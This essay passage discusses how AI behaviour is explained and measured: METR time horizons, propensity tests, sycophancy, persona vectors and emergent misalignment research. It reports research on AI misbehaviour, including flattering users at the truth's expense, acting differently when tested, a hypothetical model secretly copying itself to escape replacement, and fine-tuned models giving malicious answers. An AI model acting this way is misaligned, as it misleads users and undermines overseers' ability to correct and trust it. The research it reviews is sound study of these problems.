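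A time horizon summarises a model's results but explains them poorly. If somebody says that a model finished a 27-hour task because its horizon is 27 hours, we learn only that it finishes about half of the tasks of that length. But the horizon also helps us predict results on new tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR tries each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve, using the logarithm of the time humans take as the difficulty. The curve therefore gives a probability of success for any new task whose length we know.

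The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon in late 2025 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine a logistic curve, on which the model's chance of finishing a one-hour task was about 71%. A user who heard only the larger figure might have been surprised by how often the model failed at short tasks.

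The gap between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons also suggests why it failed. A long task may be hard only because it contains many easy steps. A model that gets each of ten sums right 95% of the time will get all ten right only 60% of the time, even if no sum is harder than the others. If a steady risk of slips had been the only problem for Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have meant an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The reported 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which suggests that some short tasks were hard for it in other ways. METR's curve accounts for only time, which is one of the 18 demands that Zhou and colleagues rate.

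Partly for this reason, a horizon depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for 14 existing models changed somewhat, though the models were the same. To estimate a horizon, METR also needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running short of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

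Predictions for other kinds of work are less secure still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task, and looks at others such as self-driving and using a computer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real work inside those companies than METR's figures suggest. Such work is often messy, and nobody can score it automatically. The 27-hour figure is consistent with this, because it is about tasks with answers that METR can check. But using it to predict how a model will do at a company's unfinished projects assumes that the capability carries over, as Tennessee's results with small classes were expected to carry over to California.

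## What it means to say that an AI model has a tendency

A model that is very good at programming may still tell its user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. AI researchers therefore study a model's propensities, or what it is inclined to do, as well as its capabilities. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but almost never do so. Another may be inclined to answer every medical question but get many of them wrong.

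Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users or flatters them at the expense of the truth. Suppose a chatbot praises a poor essay, and somebody says it flattered the user because it is sycophantic. This sounds like what Molière's candidate said about opium, especially since researchers usually measure a propensity by counting how often the behaviour occurs. If "sycophantic" means only that the model flattered people in 40% of test conversations, it summarises those conversations but doesn't explain why any of them went that way. As with extraversion, the word can still help to explain one occasion, but not the general pattern.

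Sycophancy may be the wrong explanation even for a single response. If a model praised an essay, the essay may have been good. If a model gives way when a user disagrees, the user may have given it a reason to, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. For example, a model may change its answer because a nurse says she has just taken the patient's temperature. That can look like sycophancy, but the model is responding to evidence. A model may also agree with a user's mistake because it doesn't know the right answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by first checking that the model knew the answer. If it says that 18 − 12 is 6 when asked neutrally, but 5 when the user believes it is 5, it has not simply got the sum wrong.

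### Too much and too little

A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, whereas more capability is never a disadvantage in the logistic curves that researchers use to measure ability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500. To choose correctly on this question, a model needs a level of risk aversion between −3 and 1, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

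Their formula for the probability of success multiplies two logistic curves, one for each limit:

*P = σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a′(bᵤ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²*

*a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1*

Here *θ* is the model's propensity, *bₗ* and *bᵤ* are the lower and upper limits, *r* is half the distance between them, *a* is how sharply the probability of success falls off, and *σ(x)* = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Dividing by the last term makes the probability 1 midway between the limits. The adjustment to *a* keeps it near one half at the limits, even when they are close together.

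For the gambling question *r* is 2, and if *a* is 1, then *a′* is 1.65. One of the models they tested, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B, had a risk aversion of 1.10, slightly above the upper limit. Its chance of choosing correctly is therefore

*P = σ(6.76) × σ(−0.16) / σ(3.30)² = 0.999 × 0.459 / 0.930 = 0.49*

GPT-4o, at −1.34, would have a chance of 0.99. Llama 3.2, at −2.79, was so inclined to take risks that its chance would be only 0.63. A wrong answer may come from too much caution or too little, so the researchers gave each model about 250 questions with various limits and found the value of *θ* that best fitted the results.

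Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for a capability. This means the method detects a tendency only where that tendency leads to wrong answers. A model that flatters people only when flattery doesn't harm the task would appear neutral.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. They could measure the preference for red by offering a choice between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $200, only a strong preference does.

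They then tried to predict results on other tasks. One set had 360 questions about short texts. Half of the questions could not be answered from the text, so a model that tended to answer anyway would often fail. For each model, a statistical program predicted which questions the model would get right, using the 18 ratings of a question's demands that Zhou and colleagues had devised. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the programs averaged 0.673 for models that had not been pushed towards either extreme. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised this to 0.689. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensity ratings raised the score by 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not learned from, and made no clear difference on familiar ones.

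These gains are small. They are also better evidence for the question ratings than for the estimates of *θ*, because the programs used the ratings and not the estimates.

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, using 8,376 multiple-choice questions. The propensities include risk aversion, the need for power, the five personality factors and values such as tradition. Sycophancy is not among them, though agreeableness and conformity are. One language model wrote each question for a certain range of levels of the propensity. Another used the same rubric to judge which levels would lead to the right answer, without seeing the intended range. Its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

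This checks consistency, since the questions and the judgements come from the same rubrics. Romero and colleagues did not use the battery to measure any AI system, and they expect researchers to judge the rubrics by how well they predict behaviour. They list the need for power and the valuing of power separately because psychologists distinguish them in people, but nobody knows whether a model can have one without the other.

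### What a model says it would do

Each question in the battery describes a situation and offers three options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that answers to such descriptions are a poor guide to how AI agents act. An agent is a language model inside software, called a scaffold, that gives it information and turns its output into actions such as sending emails or running programs.

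They imagine a questionnaire that tells a model its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. It says the model could secretly copy itself first and asks whether it would. The questionnaire leaves out much of what an agent in this situation would face. The agent would receive a mass of lunch plans, gossip about a rival company, a fire safety policy and an email about a new model. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nobody would list copying itself as an option. It could also act over many steps, adjusting to the result of each, and its scaffold might give it a memory and prompt it to make plans.

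Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence is directly about tendencies. Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests as agents. In another experiment they cite, researchers gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback, and afterwards it behaved well in chat but not when acting as an agent. Other evidence is less relevant because it shows that a scaffold can change what a model can do, rather than what it is inclined to do. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary.

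Despite this argument, the answers still have some value. A model that picks the red pot has really picked it, and this is evidence of a disposition to choose that way *in written questions with listed options*. Before using a questionnaire to predict what an agent will do with a company's email, researchers would have to show that the scores correlate with what agents do, as Fleeson and Gallagher did for people.

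A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The test then masks the tendency, which is still present because the weights are the same as in ordinary use.

### The model or the whole system

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tried to change the propensities they were measuring. They used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, to push each model towards one of seven levels from −3 to +3. For most models and propensities, the measured level followed the instructed one closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose introversion hardly followed the instructions (0.12).

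Tendencies can also shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to measure how close the model is to its usual persona as a helpful assistant. That closeness depended more on the user's latest message than on how close the model had been before it. Requests for technical explanations kept the model close to the persona, but it tended to drift away when users revealed that they were emotionally vulnerable or asked it to reflect on its own workings.

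A model that behaves differently with different users can still have stable dispositions. With fixed weights, it may flatter distressed users and be blunt with programmers for years. The word "sycophantic", like "agreeable", leaves out the conditions under which the behavior occurs, so "disposed to flatter users who sound distressed" describes such a model better.

We also have to specify what has the tendency. Suppose a company adds "Do not praise the user's work" to the system prompt and the flattery stops. As with a filter on harmful outputs, the product then lacks a disposition that the model inside it keeps. The reverse can happen as well. Imagine a model that flatters in only one draft out of ten, inside a scaffold that requests ten drafts and sends the one the user will probably like best. If the scaffold always prefers a flattering draft, and the drafts are independent, the user will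 receive flattery with a probability of

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65*

The system flatters users most of the time, although the model seldom does. If engineers explained the flattery by saying that "the model is sycophantic", they would look for the problem in the weights, when they could solve most of it by changing how the scaffold selects responses.

### Looking for sycophancy inside a model

When the tendency does belong to the model, we can ask what its basis is. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to a trait.

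Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one method in 2025, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, summarises. They instruct a model to show a trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another, and average the activations for each set. The difference between the averages is the trait's *persona vector*:

*v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)*

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it. Researchers call this steering, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

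Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of such vectors in OLMo-3, whose developers published versions from throughout its training. They could extract working vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy after 0.22% of the initial training on text. Adding these early vectors to the finished model still made it show the traits more. So the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant does not create these directions from nothing.

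Sycophancy may still have more than one basis. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They measured the similarity between the directions for these behaviours by cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the early layers of one model, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction (0.99), but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. Praise had a separate direction throughout. Steering along any one of the three directions mainly changed the corresponding behaviour.

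If our evidence that the chatbot is sycophantic is that it gives in to users about arithmetic, that evidence may have little to do with why it praised the essay. "Sycophantic" covers at least two tendencies, much as "dormitive" could.

Models also differ in how they represent sycophancy internally. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguished sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. In Google's Gemma 3, the vectors for the two had a cosine of 0.84, and steering with either vector changed the rates of both kinds by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the cosine was −0.11. Steering with the opinion vector changed the rate of sycophancy about opinions by 59 points, but steering with the fact vector changed that rate by only 19. This looks like multiple realisation, though Baez and colleagues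 warn that accidental differences between their two sets of conversations may have affected the vectors.

A vector can also reduce sycophancy without being its basis. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had extracted without any data about sycophancy. The study measured how much the models preferred the user's opinion. On average, the role vectors reduced this preference 68% as much as a vector built to target sycophancy in one model, and 98% as much in the other. They were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built vector, so they may have masked the sycophancy without changing its basis. In the second model, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average, so some of the effect may have come from simply disturbing the model.

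The name "sycophancy vector" can also mislead. Researchers find such a vector by comparing sycophantic answers with others, so if they say that a model flatters because its sycophancy vector is active, they may only be giving another dormitive virtue explanation, this time about the model's internals. The claim has more content if they can use the vector to predict something they did not use to find it, such as the behavior of another model or of a model after further training.

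### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best evidence about a tendency's basis comes from a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. The model answered maliciously 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

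In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to get money quickly. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a very large number of components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became much more active after the training. In ordinary text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

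One proposed explanation for why fine-tuning on bad advice causes wider misbehavior is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a bad character, because such a character is likely to give bad advice, and that character is also likely to suggest robbing banks. This explanation is more informative than "it misbehaves because it is misaligned", and it led to a successful prediction. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no malicious answers in the standard test until more of the examples were bad.

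Wang and colleagues found nine other features that could produce misaligned answers, many of them connected with sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did produce factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four models whose weights are public. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice led to misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. Strengthening one feature in a well-behaved Gemma 3 model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, and weakening one in a misaligned Gemma 2 model reduced it to about 1%. Randomly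 chosen features had almost no effect. But in two of the models, weakening the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour, which it should have done if that feature were the whole basis of the tendency.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested for a basis more directly. He had the model Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. He obtained a small set of directions from the differences in activations and recorded them before any bad training. He then removed or added these directions at various times, and did the same with random directions for comparison.

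| Change | Misaligned answers | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training only | 27.7% | Not applicable |
| Directions removed throughout the bad training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Directions added to the original model, with no bad training | Up to 45.4% | None |
| Directions removed after the bad training | 36% fewer than without removal | No reduction |

These results make it hard to dismiss the directions as mere correlates, like the electrical conductivity of the rod that set off Block's bomb. Adding them was enough to produce the behaviour, and removing them during training prevented it. However, removing them afterwards eliminated only about a third of it. Either the finished tendency has other bases too, or this way of removing directions works less well after training. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the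 training examples, so Nadaf may have removed the model's capacity to represent any bad character rather than something specific to misalignment. He also used only one model.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different account, in which harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its personas apart. To compare the two accounts, the paper proposes combining harmful training with extra training that preserves the differences between personas. If the assistant still turned malicious, its shift towards a bad character would not depend on losing the ability to keep personas apart. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) raises the question of whether the bad persona is coherent enough to explain everything such a model does.

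The persona features are probably one of several bases for emergent misalignment. They help cause the behaviour, and researchers can identify them without first observing it, but no single feature accounts for all of it. Evidence about the basis of ordinary sycophancy is weaker, because researchers derive the sycophancy vectors from the behaviour itself, and these vectors differ more between models.

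Fine-tuning that corrects a model's behavior may still leave part of the basis for the old tendency in place. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked nearly as well (0.5%), but the resulting model wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice may therefore have mainly masked a remaining tendency.

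### Wanting as a disposition

We might say that a model flattered the user because it *wanted* to please him, instead of calling the model sycophantic. According to Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, this is also an explanation by a disposition. He held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, on his view, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

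Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply Stalnaker's view to language agents that other researchers had placed in a simulated town called Smallville. The scaffold gave each agent a file of sentences recording its goals and observations. It passed the important sentences to a language model, which made plans. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. They conclude that on this view such agents have beliefs and desires.

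Other theories require more. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Representationalists hold that a belief or desire must be a state inside the agent that represents something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think almost all the theories they consider, including representationalism, suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires. People who think desire requires a capacity for pleasure will disagree.

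If Stalnaker is right, the explanation "it invited the neighbours because it wanted a party" is open to the dormitive objection but usually survives it. The desire connects the invitations with the questions about activities, and we can use it to predict that the agent would choose another place if it learned the first was closed. We could not predict any of this from "it invited the neighbours because it is disposed to invite neighbours".

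The weakness of the view is that we attribute beliefs and desires together, so a single act fits many combinations of them. A chatbot may praise an essay because it wants to please the writer and believes praise will do so, or because it wants the conversation to end and believes a satisfied writer will leave. Or it may have neither desire, only a habit of praising essays. We can test for the habit by telling the chatbot that this writer finds praise insulting. If it wants to please the writer and believes us, it will stop. If it keeps praising the essay, "it wanted to please him" was probably the wrong explanation, even though it fitted the first conversation.

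With a language agent, we can also look for what underlies the desire. We could delete the sentence about the party from the agent's file, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the invitations stop. If they do, the sentence was part of the causal basis of the desire. It was only part of it, because the sentence would not have led to any invitations if the scaffold had never passed the file to the language model.
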